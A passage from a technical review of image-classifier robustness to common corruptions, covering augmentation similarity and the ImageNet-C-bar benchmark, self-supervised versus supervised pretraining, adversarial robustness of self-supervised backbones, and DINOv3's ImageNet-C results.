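They began with a toy experiment in which they trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single type of simple transformation. As in AugMix, they overlaid randomly transformed copies of each training image. They then tested the networks on images with motion blur, which none of them had seen in training. Networks trained with geometric transformations did much better than one trained on clean images, while colour transformations didn't help. This is probably because several slightly shifted copies of a photograph, when overlaid, look like a photograph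 taken with a moving camera.

PRIME shows the same effect with noise. Modas and colleagues left out added noise because of the benchmark's rules, but PRIME's colour transformations alone raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on the noise corruptions from 27.3 to 67.4 per cent on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Blending a recoloured image with the original produces speckles that look like noise. Similarly, Rusak and colleagues noticed that robustness to snow improved when the generator could make small patterns, which resemble snowflakes.

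### Minimal sample distance

To test this idea beyond a few examples, Mintun and colleagues needed a measure of how alike two transformations are. Comparing pixels would not work, since two noise patterns can look the same and differ at every pixel. They used a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only ordinary augmentation, and took the features $\hat f(x)$ from its last hidden layer. They described a transformation $t$ by the average shift it causes in those features:

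$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right]$$

An augmentation method yields a whole distribution of transformations, and a corruption yields another. Let $\mu_{\text{aug}}$ and $\mu_{\text{cor}}$ be the means of $f$ over the two distributions. An obvious way to compare them is to measure the distance between these means:

$$d_{\text{mean}} = \left\|\,\mu_{\text{aug}} - \mu_{\text{cor}}\,\right\|$$

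This distance between means predicts robustness poorly. Suppose a share $q$ of the augmented training images has impulse noise and the rest have motion blur. The mixture's mean is then $1-q$ times as far from the mean of impulse noise as the mean of motion blur is, so at $q = 0.1$ the distance is 90 per cent of its maximum. But when Mintun and colleagues trained networks on such mixtures, the error on impulse noise stayed low until $q$ was almost zero. A network apparently needs only a few noisy examples to learn to handle noise. A broad augmentation method can therefore help with many corruptions even if its mean is far from all of them.

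They replaced the mean of the augmentation with its closest sample, and called the result the minimal sample distance (MSD):

$$\mathrm{MSD} = \min_{t\in A}\left\|\,f(t) - \mu_{\text{cor}}\,\right\|$$

Here $A$ is a set of 100,000 transformations drawn from the augmentation method. A larger sample can lower the minimum but cannot raise it.

Mintun and colleagues then took the nine simple transformations used in AugMix, five geometric and four colour, and used each of their $2^9 = 512$ subsets as an augmentation scheme. They trained networks with these schemes and compared each scheme's MSD to a corruption with the network's error on that corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation was above 0.6, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely. It was highest for impulse noise, at 0.90. The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness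 (0.27).

These correlations may be confounded, because a scheme with more transformations will tend to have a sample close to any corruption, and the extra variety might help for some other reason. A second experiment addresses much of this concern. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, sorted them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on fixed subsets. About 1,000 transformations picked at random did as well as all of AugMix, and about 100 were enough when they picked the closest ones. Picking the most distant ones lowered accuracy by around 5 points. Training only on the closest raised it by only about 1 point, which again suggests that a network doesn't need to see similar transformations often.

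### Choosing corruptions unlike the old ones

If similarity to the test corruptions explains much of the gain, the gain should shrink on dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built a benchmark to check this. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, including warps, blurs, colour distortions and patterns that hide parts of the image. From these they assembled 100,000 candidate sets of ten. To keep the difficulty the same, they required a standard network's average error on each set to be within one point of its error on the original benchmark.

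For every candidate set, Mintun and colleagues measured how far each new corruption was from the nearest old one, using the distance between means, and averaged these distances. The distance between means is suitable because it compares individual corruptions rather than broad mixtures. The ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance became the new benchmark. They fixed this procedure before looking at results for any augmentation method, so they did not pick corruptions on which particular methods fail.

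The ImageNet version is ImageNet-C-bar, which papers write with a bar over the C. It has blue, brown, plasma and Perlin noise, single-frequency noise, concentric sine waves, a checkerboard that covers parts of the image, sparkles, inverse sparkles, and caustic refraction, a distortion like that of light through rippling water. CIFAR-10-C-bar shares five of these and adds others, such as colour fringes and a pinch-and-twirl warp. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* uses both the older C benchmarks and the newer C-bar benchmarks, and describes the older ones as covering real-world corruptions and the newer ones as more diverse and dissimilar. ImageNet-C-bar is therefore a demanding test of generalization, but it poorly predicts how a camera system will perform outdoors, because few photographs contain distortions such as concentric sine waves.

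### How much of the gain remained

The table gives average ResNet-50 errors reported by Mintun and colleagues. The last column is each method's gain over the baseline on ImageNet-C-bar divided by its gain on ImageNet-C. AutoAugment searches for good combinations of ordinary image operations, Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches, and Stylized ImageNet adds training images restyled as paintings.

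| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on each (points) | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 / 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 / 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 / 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 / 5.3 | 60% |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 / 3.8 | 41% |
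| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 / 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 / 9.4 | 55% |

Every method lost part of its gain on the new corruptions, some far more than others. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were practically tied on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian, unsurprisingly given that it trains on one of ImageNet-C's own corruptions, was barely better than the baseline on the new ones. On CIFAR-10-C-bar, AutoAugment kept 80 per cent of its gain, AugMix 70 per cent and Patch Gaussian 33 per cent.

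The shares are approximate because, for ANT and DeepAugment, Mintun and colleagues used networks that the methods' developers had trained with different settings from the baseline. In Modas and colleagues' own comparison, AugMix kept 71 per cent of its gain on ImageNet, DeepAugment 62 per cent and PRIME 61 per cent. PRIME stayed ahead of AugMix, but its lead shrank from 6.7 points to 3.1. Modas and colleagues found that PRIME's training images come about twice as close to ImageNet-C's corruptions as AugMix's do, and offered this as an explanation for PRIME's better score. If they are right, PRIME should lose some of its advantage on corruptions of a different kind, which is probably why its lead shrank.

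The average over ten corruptions also hides large differences between them. ANT cut the error on blue noise from 68.6 to 35.8 per cent, which accounts for most of its gain on ImageNet-C-bar. On the other nine together, ANT improved on the baseline by only about 0.6 points. Blue noise is arguably not a new corruption, since Mintun and colleagues admitted that it is conceptually close to impulse noise and that their distance measure may have failed in this case. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment's error would be 57.3 per cent and Patch Gaussian's 57.2, against 57.4 for the baseline.

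Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training is not enough to make them unseen, because data augmentation can produce similar effects. For example, a network trained on overlaid shifted images has in effect trained on blur. Mintun and colleagues recommended treating corruptions like other machine learning data and holding out a test set of dissimilar ones. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning cannot serve as this test set because they are too similar to the main fifteen.

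Augmentation can also improve robustness to corruptions that differ from those in ImageNet-C. On corruptions chosen to be unlike them, DeepAugment with AugMix had an error rate 9.4 points lower than the baseline's, or about 6.7 points lower with blue noise excluded. Methods that used a wider range of transformations generally kept more of their gains than noise-based ones, as one would expect if a wider range is more likely to include something close to a new corruption.

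In one test, data augmentation also reduced errors on real blurry photographs, but by only about a third as much as on synthetic blur. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry images from Flickr. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered ResNet-50's error on them from 58.7 to 51.7 per cent. The same training lowered its average error on ImageNet-C's four synthetic blurs from 65 to 45 per cent.

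### Is similarity the whole explanation?

To check whether ImageNet-C-bar is harder for all robust networks, Mintun and colleagues tested five that do not rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness. Two had errors within about a point of each other on the two benchmarks, and the other three did 2 to 3 points better on ImageNet-C-bar. This supports their explanation, although at least one of the five, Noisy Student, also uses augmentation in training.

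Stylized ImageNet fits less well, because it kept only a third of its gain even though paintings look nothing like any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggested that it mainly changes texture and so may help most with fine-grained corruptions, which are less common in ImageNet-C-bar. If so, a method can also lose its gain because the two benchmarks contain different proportions of fine and coarse corruptions.

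Results from 2026 support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues' method resets a network's early layers, and a variant freezes them early in training. Neither uses special augmentation. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, both lowered the mCE of Wide ResNet-50 by about 16 points on ImageNet-C but by only 5 to 6 points on ImageNet-C-bar. Most of the gain failed to carry over even though no augmented image resembled a test corruption. Both methods also improved four other architectures on both benchmarks, though by less.

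*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) argues that augmentation improves robustness by producing many images close to the original, rather than close to the test corruption. AugMix produces many such images and was among the most robust methods, whereas a style-based augmentation produced none and gave no gain in robustness. The latter result is hard to reconcile with Stylized ImageNet's gain of 5.7 points on ImageNet-C. It is also difficult to tell from AugMix which kind of closeness matters, because its overlaid copies both stay close to the original and resemble blur.

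Yang and colleagues also added their two techniques to training on full ImageNet with AugMix, AutoAugment and three other common methods, ten combinations in all. Every combination improved on ImageNet-C, by an average of 2.7 points of mCE. On ImageNet-C-bar, six got worse, and results worsened by about 0.3 points on average. Yang and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, which is true of the average over four benchmarks but not of ImageNet-C-bar.

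## Self-supervised against supervised pretraining under corruption

A network's robustness may depend on its pretraining task as well as on how its training images are augmented. A network trained on labels needs to learn only the features that separate the classes, and some of those, such as fine texture, disappear under noise or blur. A self-supervised task might force the network to learn other features.

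An early test of this idea kept the labels and added a second task. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with an extra output that predicted each image's rotation. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(x,y) + \frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{r}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rot}}\big(R_r(x), r\big)$$

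where $R_r(x)$ is the image turned by $r$ = 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and $\lambda$, set to 0.5, is the weight of the extra task. Their reasoning was that texture may be enough to recognise a zebra but not to tell which way up it is, so the network has to learn about shape.

Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 72.3 to 76.9 per cent, while clean accuracy rose only from 94.7 to 95.5 per cent. The gains were largest for Gaussian noise (11.6 points) and glass blur (11.4), and accuracy fell slightly only for JPEG compression.

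These networks learned from labels throughout training, with the rotation task as a regulariser, whereas self-supervised pretraining uses no labels to train the backbone. The result shows that an extra objective can add robustness, but not whether a backbone trained without labels is more robust than one trained with them.

### Frozen backbones on altered datasets

In *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, Zhong and colleagues (2022) compared published ResNet-50 networks, two supervised and nine self-supervised, all pretrained on clean ImageNet images. The self-supervised methods included SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL, SimSiam, Barlow Twins, SwAV and DeepCluster. BYOL and SimSiam predict the features of one view from another without contrasting different images. Barlow Twins also discourages redundant features, and SwAV and DeepCluster match the clusters that views fall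 into. Zhong and colleagues call all of these methods contrastive.

The experiments used frozen networks and a nearest-neighbour classifier on five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (ten classes at a higher resolution), one dataset of car models and one of aircraft types. The images were altered by gamma distortion or shuffling instead of the ImageNet-C corruptions. Gamma distortion changes a pixel value $v$ to $255\,(v/255)^\gamma$, which brightens the image for $\gamma = 0.2$ and darkens it for $\gamma = 5$. Shuffling cuts the image into a grid and rearranges either the pieces or the pixels within each piece. Strong shuffling makes the content unrecognisable, so much of this test goes beyond common corruptions.

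On average, the supervised networks lost 39.8 and 40.7 per cent of their clean accuracy, and the contrastive ones 32.8 to 36.5 per cent.

The interpretation of such a loss depends on whether Zhong and colleagues also altered the reference images, whose labels decide the prediction. They refer to corrupted test sets in one place, but elsewhere say they apply a single fixed transformation, such as one particular rearrangement, to the entire dataset. The scores fit the second description. After full fine-tuning, a supervised network reached 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 images whose pixels had been shuffled within each of sixteen blocks, which would be surprisingly high for a network fine-tuned only on intact images.

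So the experiment probably measures how well the features separate classes when both the training and test images are altered. With ImageNet-C, the classifier is instead trained on clean images and tested on corrupted ones.

The relative drop also makes networks with low clean accuracy look more robust than they are. A MoCo-v2 network had the smallest drop, 32.8 per cent, but was less accurate than the first supervised network on the altered versions of all five datasets. Averaged over the datasets, MoCo-v2 scored 53.3 per cent on clean images and 36.4 per cent on altered ones, compared with 63.0 and 39.8 per cent for the supervised network. The best contrastive networks reached about 41 per cent on altered images, little more than one percentage point above the supervised network.

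The result was clearer for vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, DINO was more accurate than DeiT, a supervised transformer, on both clean images (96.7 vs 95.4 per cent) and corrupted ones (76.5 vs 71.5 per cent). MAE had a slightly smaller relative drop than DINO (20.0 vs 20.9 per cent), but it reached only 61.6 per cent on corrupted images because its accuracy on clean images was 77.1 per cent.

### After full fine-tuning

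In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues report updating all the weights of eight networks for ten epochs on each of five datasets. The table compares the average relative drop over those datasets before and after this training.

| Pretraining | Frozen backbone | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 39.8% | 26.1% |
| MoCo-v2 | 35.7% | 21.5% |
| SimSiam | 34.4% | 21.6% |
| SwAV | 34.5% | 22.8% |
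| DeepCluster-v2 | 36.0% | 23.7% |
| SimCLR-v2 | 36.5% | 24.4% |
| BYOL | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Barlow Twins | 34.7% | 28.7% |

After fine-tuning, six of the seven contrastive networks still lost less than the supervised one, but the average advantage of all seven shrank from 4.5 points to about 2. The ranking also changed, with Barlow Twins going from one of the smaller losses with a frozen backbone to the largest after fine-tuning. The optimiser may have contributed, since Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Barlow Twins, BYOL, SwAV and DeepCluster with AdamW and the other four networks with plain stochastic gradient descent.

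Fine-tuning also removed the disadvantage in clean accuracy. On car models, MoCo-v2 now scored 85.7 per cent on clean images and 51.7 on altered ones, against 75.1 and 39.6 for the supervised network. Its lead was therefore 10.6 points on clean images and only slightly larger, at 12.1 points, on altered ones.

### When the pretraining images are corrupted

The advantage reversed when Zhong and colleagues altered the images used for pretraining and tested on images altered in the same way. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, MoCo-v2 lost an average of 28.0 per cent of its accuracy over eight alterations. Zhong and colleagues report an average loss of 6.65 per cent for supervised training, but the eight losses they list average 11.0 per cent. The corrected gap is still large, at 17 points rather than 21. When the images were cut into 64 pieces and rearranged, MoCo-v2 lost 58.4 per cent and supervised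 training lost 24.5 per cent.

On CIFAR-10, supervised training lost 16.7 per cent on average, and four self-supervised methods lost between 20.3 and 25.2. The order was the same when pretraining used altered images and testing used clean ones, with supervised training losing about 33 per cent and MoCo-v2 about 38.

Zhong and colleagues suspected that random cropping was responsible. MoCo learns by matching two crops of an image, which makes sense when both look like plausible pictures of the same scene. If the image is shuffled before it is cropped, each crop contains a different jumble of pieces. To test this, they cropped and recoloured the CIFAR-10 images first and shuffled them afterwards, so that every training image had the same arrangement. MoCo's average loss over four kinds of shuffling fell from 22.9 to 6.0 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent for supervised training in the same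 order. Most of the reversal therefore came from augmenting images that had already been shuffled, although MoCo can't simply drop augmentation as supervised training can.

Contrastive pretraining was more robust than supervised pretraining to faults affecting the whole dataset. Zhong and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 training images with synthetic ones from a generative network and tested on real images. Supervised accuracy fell from 87.8 to 80.0 per cent, while MoCo's fell only from 82.6 to 82.2. When they pretrained on a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, MoCo lost 0.7 per cent of its accuracy and supervised training lost 3.2 per cent, but MoCo was far less accurate to begin with.

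In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found SimCLR much more sensitive to corruption than supervised learning when both used the same augmentations. On CIFAR-10 with fog or frost, supervised accuracy stayed fairly stable as severity increased, while SimCLR's could drop from about 80 to 40 per cent. They corrupted the data before pretraining, giving each image one corruption that stayed the same in every epoch, and tested on images with the same type and severity of corruption. The finding therefore agrees with Zhong and colleagues' experiments on altered pretraining data, and only seems to contradict the result for frozen backbones. It does not show how a SimCLR network pretrained on clean photographs copes with fog later.

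Labels help with fog because a supervised network is trained on many images of the same class with different fog, and can learn that the fog is irrelevant. SimCLR is trained to match two views of one foggy image. Both views contain the same fog, so the fog is as useful as the object for matching them.

Van Assel and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models. Each image has useful components plus random noise in separate directions. The augmentation adds fresh noise of the same kind, with strength $\alpha$, along with some unrelated noise. Given unlimited data, supervised learning reaches the solution it would have found on clean data, whatever $\alpha$ is. Joint embedding, their name for methods that match the features of two views, does so only if

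$$\alpha^2 > \max_i\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} - \frac{\lambda_i^{\Theta}}{\lambda_i^{\Gamma}}\right)$$

and reconstruction, the family that includes MAE, only if

$$\alpha^2 > \max_i\left(\frac{\lambda_i^{\Gamma}}{\eta^2} - \frac{\lambda_i^{\Theta}}{\lambda_i^{\Gamma}} - 1\right)$$

Here $\lambda_i^{\Gamma}$ is the variance of the corruption in noise direction $i$, and $\lambda_i^{\Theta}$ is the variance that the unrelated augmentation adds there. Over the useful components, $\delta$ is the smallest value of $s_j/(s_j+t_j)$ and $\eta$ is the smallest value of $s_j/\sqrt{s_j+t_j}$, where $s_j$ is the variance of component $j$ and $t_j$ is the variance the augmentation adds to it.

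With a single useful component, $s=4$, $t=1$, and an unrelated augmentation that does not affect the noise direction, joint embedding needs $\alpha^2 > 0.25$, however strong the corruption is. Reconstruction needs $\alpha^2 > \lambda^{\Gamma}/3.2 - 1$. For a corruption with variance $\lambda^{\Gamma} = 2$, this threshold is negative, so no matching augmentation is necessary, but for variance 40 it is 11.5. The threshold rises because a reconstruction method has to reproduce whatever varies most in the pixels, which under heavy corruption is the noise.

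Results with deep networks largely matched the theory. Van Assel and colleagues pretrained models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet corrupted with pixelation, Gaussian noise or zoom blur, then trained linear probes. Between severity 1 and severity 5, MAE lost an average of 25.1 per cent of its accuracy, BYOL 12.4 per cent and DINO 10.5 per cent. Linear probing puts MAE at some disadvantage, because its features generally need fine-tuning to perform well.

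Adding the matching corruption to the augmentations often recovered lost accuracy. For SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with severity-4 fog, it raised accuracy from 49.0 to 67.1 per cent. It helped in 54 of 80 combinations of corruption type and severity. It helped least often with BYOL (60 per cent of the combinations tested) and most often with VICReg (85 per cent), a method related to Barlow Twins.

### Pretraining tasks compared on ImageNet-C

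Some developers have to pretrain on corrupted images because they collect them in poor conditions, but more often developers pretrain and fine-tune on clean images and encounter corruption only in use. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) tested the clean-training case in *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* for several pretraining tasks in which a network restores a damaged image.

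Masked frequency modelling (MFM) splits an image into coarse structure (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies), removes one of the two, and trains the network to predict what is missing. The paper that introduced MFM compared it with denoising, deblurring, super-resolution (restoring detail after heavy downscaling) and predicting masked patches. The self-supervised networks were pretrained on ImageNet without labels, then fine-tuned on clean, labelled ImageNet images. The supervised networks had no pretraining stage.

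| Pretraining task | Transformer: clean accuracy | Transformer: mCE | ResNet-50: clean accuracy | ResNet-50: mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 81.8% | 48.5 | 78.1% | 77.0 |
| Masked patches | 82.9% | 52.3 | 77.7% | 77.0 |
| Super-resolution | 82.4% | 46.3 | 77.9% | 73.6 |
| Deblurring | 81.7% | 49.2 | 78.0% | 74.8 |
| Denoising | 82.7% | 47.8 | 77.5% | 78.0 |
| Masked frequencies | 83.1% | 47.5 | 78.5% | 74.2 |

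The masked-patch method is MAE for the transformer and the similar SimMIM for ResNet-50. MAE's clean accuracy was 1.1 points higher than supervised training's, but its mCE was 3.8 points worse, or roughly three more errors per hundred corrupted images. Self-supervision therefore does not bring robustness by itself, and the loss would not have been visible from clean accuracy alone.

Denoising pretraining used Gaussian noise, one of the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, but helped surprisingly little. The denoising transformer's mCE was only 0.7 points better than the supervised transformer's, and on ResNet-50 denoising had the worst mCE of all. Fine-tuning on clean images may have undone a larger benefit, but the results do not include mCE before fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues conclude that pretraining on restoration tasks generally produces more robust models than masking patches does, which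 holds for every comparison in the table except denoising on ResNet-50.

Models that were more robust to corruption were not always more robust to adversarial attacks. The supervised ResNet-50 had the highest accuracy under a simple one-step attack, at 20.2 per cent against 15.8 to 18.5 per cent for the pretrained versions, but three of those versions had a clearly better mCE. Among the transformers, MAE was the least robust to both corruption and adversarial attacks.

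The 2026 comparison in *From Semantics to Pixels* gives MFM the same mCE of 47.5, so that figure is probably not a new measurement.

*Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?* (Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues, 2023) runs the corruption test on six self-supervised methods, including contrastive ones, which Xie and colleagues did not test. It uses frozen ResNet-50 backbones with linear classifiers trained on clean ImageNet images. The self-supervised networks have mCEs of 70.5 to 76.0, compared with 76.7 for a supervised ResNet-50, which looks like a small advantage for self-supervision.

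The two sets of numbers are almost certainly on different scales. Chhipa and colleagues give Barlow Twins a score of 46 under brightness changes. If that were a corruption error relative to AlexNet, whose error on brightened images is 56.5 per cent, Barlow Twins would misclassify 26 per cent of brightened images, fewer than the 28.2 per cent of clean images it misclassifies. The same contradiction arises for the other five methods. All six scores must be plain error rates, while the supervised score is relative to AlexNet.

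The result reverses when the networks are compared on a common scale. Over the fifteen standard corruptions, the self-supervised networks misclassify about 73 to 78 per cent of images, and the supervised ResNet-50 about 61 per cent. The self-supervised networks' higher clean error explains some of this gap, but very little of it for DINO, whose clean error was 24.7 per cent against the supervised network's 23.9. Differences in image processing could also have contributed, because Chhipa and colleagues took the supervised figures from Hendrycks and Dietterich instead of rerunning that network. Their ranking of the self-supervised methods, with SwAV and DINO ahead of SimCLR and SimSiam, is also hard to interpret, because pretraining ranged from 100 to 800 epochs.

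### Does spreading out the features help?

Zhong and colleagues proposed that contrastive networks do better on altered downstream images because they spread their features more evenly. Supervised training rewards a network for giving all images of a class nearly the same features, which may discard information that would be useful when the usual cues fail. They measured the spread with

$$U = -\ln\left(\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\exp\left(-2\,d_{ab}^{\,2}\right)\right)$$

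where $n$ is the number of images and $d_{ab}$ is the distance between the feature vectors of images $a$ and $b$, each scaled to length 1. If all images have the same features, $U$ is 0. It grows as the features move apart.

On CIFAR-10, MoCo-v2 ended training with a uniformity above 2.5, while supervised networks stayed between about 1.25 and 2.2. The spread within each class grew during MoCo training and shrank during supervised training. It also shrank with supervised contrastive learning, which uses a loss like MoCo's but treats images with the same label as positive pairs. This suggests that the labels, rather than the form of the loss, cause the spread to shrink.

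One experiment tested whether uniformity affects robustness by adding to the supervised loss a small term that rewarded uniformity in one run and penalised it in another.

| CIFAR-10 training | Uniformity on clean images | Clean | Darkened | Pixels shuffled within blocks | Blocks shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1.98 | 94.2% | 72.9% | 37.9% | 39.7% |
| Uniformity rewarded | 2.69 | 94.2% | 74.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% |
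| Uniformity penalised | 1.12 | 94.6% | 71.5% | 36.2% | 37.9% |

Accuracy on the altered images moved in the predicted direction in all six cases, and accuracy on clean images barely fell. This is better evidence than a correlation across published networks, because only one term in the loss changed. But the experiment used one small network, one dataset and three alterations, of which only the darkening resembles a common corruption. It shows that more uniform features can help a supervised network, but it is still unknown how much of the contrastive advantage they account for.

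### Or is it the augmentation?

Contrastive recipes usually include strong colour changes and blur, which standard supervised recipes often omit. Zhong and colleagues chose gamma distortion because it is not a standard augmentation. But random brightness and contrast changes resemble it, and by the minimal sample distance argument, a few similar training images can be enough to improve robustness.

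If augmentation explains the contrastive networks' advantage, it should be largest under gamma distortion and absent under shuffling, which no standard augmentation imitates. With frozen ResNet-50 backbones, the two supervised networks lost an average of 16 and 12 per cent of their accuracy under gamma distortion, and the contrastive ones lost 7 to 11. Under shuffling, the supervised networks lost 52 and 55 per cent, and the contrastive ones 44 to 50. The advantage was proportionally larger under gamma distortion, but it did not disappear under shuffling. Perhaps aggressive cropping makes a network depend less on the layout of the whole image.

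The results for transformers are stronger evidence that the training recipe explains the difference in robustness. When Zhong and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images, the original supervised vision transformer lost 24.2 per cent of its accuracy, while DeiT lost 4.9 per cent and the self-supervised DINO lost 4.0 per cent. DeiT is also supervised but is trained with much heavier augmentation. Averaged over all alterations, the gap between the two supervised transformers was larger than the gap between DeiT and DINO on all three datasets.

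A decisive experiment would train supervised and contrastive networks on the same clean images with the same augmentations, then corrupt only the downstream test images. Zhong et al. and Van Assel et al. both matched the augmentations in their own training runs, but they also corrupted the pretraining data when comparing the two kinds of learning.

### Adversarial attacks before and after fine-tuning

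In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy compared one supervised and seven self-supervised ResNet-50 networks under adversarial attacks rather than common corruptions. They used attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image and universal attacks that apply one perturbation to every image.

On ImageNet, the supervised network lost 55 per cent of its accuracy under attack. MoCo-v3 lost 46 per cent, and BYOL, VICReg and Barlow Twins lost 48 or 49. DINO did no better than the supervised network, and SwAV did slightly worse, at 57 per cent. The pattern was similar on other classification datasets under linear probing, where the supervised network lost 60 per cent and the self-supervised networks lost 51 to 60.

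Full fine-tuning narrowed the gap considerably. It made all the networks more robust on average, cutting the loss from image-specific attacks from 60 to 49 per cent and the loss from universal attacks from 49 to 43 per cent. For image-specific attacks, the correlation between vulnerability on ImageNet and vulnerability on the new task fell from 0.88 under linear probing to 0.36 after fine-tuning. For universal attacks, it hardly changed, from 0.94 to 0.93. Whether a backbone's robustness survives fine-tuning can therefore depend even on the type of attack.

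How supervised pretraining compares with self-supervised pretraining can also depend on the dataset. Under a one-step attack, the supervised network lost the least accuracy with linear probing on both CIFAR-10 (53 per cent, against 58 to 79 for the self-supervised networks) and CIFAR-100. After fine-tuning, it lost the most on CIFAR-10 (35 per cent, against 17 to 31) but was close to the best on CIFAR-100 (28 per cent, against 26 to 57).

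Çağatan and colleagues also compared BYOL networks pretrained with the same objective but different augmentations. Under universal attacks, the standard version lost 39 per cent of its accuracy, the version without colour distortion lost 46 per cent, and the version with only cropping and colour changes lost 48 per cent. The difference was smaller under image-specific attacks, where the standard version lost 56 per cent and the other two each lost 60 per cent. Augmentation thus affects adversarial robustness, though these differences are smaller than the gap between the best and worst self-supervised methods.

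The uniformity explanation did not hold for adversarial attacks. Gupta and colleagues had earlier argued that evenly spread features make contrastive networks easier to attack, but Çağatan and colleagues found no meaningful correlation on CIFAR-10 between adversarial robustness and the distances within and between classes.

The choice of pretraining mattered less consistently in segmentation and detection. With frozen backbones on PASCAL VOC, attacks on segmentation reduced the self-supervised networks' scores by 73 to 76 per cent and the supervised network's by 78 per cent. In a person-detection test, the self-supervised networks lost 75 to 85 per cent and the supervised network lost 79 per cent. On COCO, however, the supervised detector lost 67 per cent, while the one built on Barlow Twins lost only 50 per cent.

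## DINOv3 and LAION-C: robustness of models trained on very large image collections

Most of the networks compared so far learned from the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. Many newer backbones learn from hundreds of millions or billions of web images, and the best of them do far better on ImageNet-C. It is hard to say why, because web collections may already contain many blurred, noisy and foggy pictures.

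### DINOv3 and its rivals on ImageNet-C

DINOv3 keeps the self-distillation of DINO and the masked-patch objective of DINOv2, at a much larger scale. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts. They grouped the images by content and sampled evenly across the groups, which left 1.689 billion. They then added images that resembled those in standard research datasets, and some of the datasets themselves, including ImageNet. One training batch in ten contained only ImageNet images. The network has 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 1.1 billion for DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images.

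To compare backbones, Siméoni and colleagues froze each one, trained a linear classifier on clean ImageNet images and tested it on ImageNet-C. They used images 448 or 512 pixels on a side, depending on the model's patch size, so that every model processed 1,024 patches. The results are headed "classification accuracy", but the ImageNet-C column gives mCE, so lower is better. The last column below gives a rough accuracy, calculated from mCE using AlexNet's average error of 79 per cent.

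| Model | Learned from | Parameters (billions, rounded) | Clean accuracy | mCE | Rough accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images | 7 | 88.4% | 19.6 | 85% |
| PEcore | Images and text | 2 | 89.3% | 22.7 | 82% |
| DINOv2 | Images | 1 | 87.3% | 24.1 | 81% |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | Several other models | 1 | 88.0% | 27.1 | 79% |
| AIMv2 | Images and text | 3 | 87.9% | 29.5 | 77% |
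| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 1 | 89.1% | 30.0 | 76% |
| Web-DINO | Images | 7 | 85.9% | 31.2 | 75% |
| EVA-CLIP | Images and text | 18 | 87.9% | 33.0 | 74% |
| Franca | Images | 1 | 84.8% | 40.0 | 68% |

Clean accuracy does not explain this ranking. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, but it loses about 13 points under corruption, while DINOv3 loses about 4.

Model size doesn't explain the differences in robustness either. Web-DINO is as big as DINOv3 but does worse than DINOv2, which is a seventh of the size. EVA-CLIP, the biggest model, comes second to last. Web-DINO was scaled up on uncurated data, so the selection of images may matter more than their number. But the training recipes also differ, and DINOv3 had the advantage of training on ImageNet itself throughout pretraining. The best and worst models in the table both learned from images alone, so the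 comparison gives little evidence for preferring either self-supervision or captions.

A model can also score well without web data. The ImageNet-only network trained on discrete adversarial images had an mCE of 31.4, level with Web-DINO and better than EVA-CLIP. However, all its weights were trained for ImageNet classification, whereas the web models had only a linear classifier trained for that task.

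The published ImageNet-C files are only 224 pixels wide, so the models probably received corrupted images that had also been enlarged and slightly softened. All nine had this disadvantage, but it makes their scores harder to compare with those of networks tested at 224 pixels.

DINOv3 also did well in detection under changed conditions. Siméoni and colleagues trained a detector on the frozen backbone and tested it on COCO and on COCO-O, which has the same kinds of object in harder settings, such as clutter, occlusion and unusual lighting. A rival detector with a fine-tuned backbone, PEspatial (a relative of PEcore), was only 0.3 points behind on COCO (65.3 against 65.6 AP) but 2.4 points behind on COCO-O (64.0 against 66.4). This fits the idea that freezing the backbone protects robustness, but the two systems differ in nearly every other way, and COCO-O does not test common corruptions directly.

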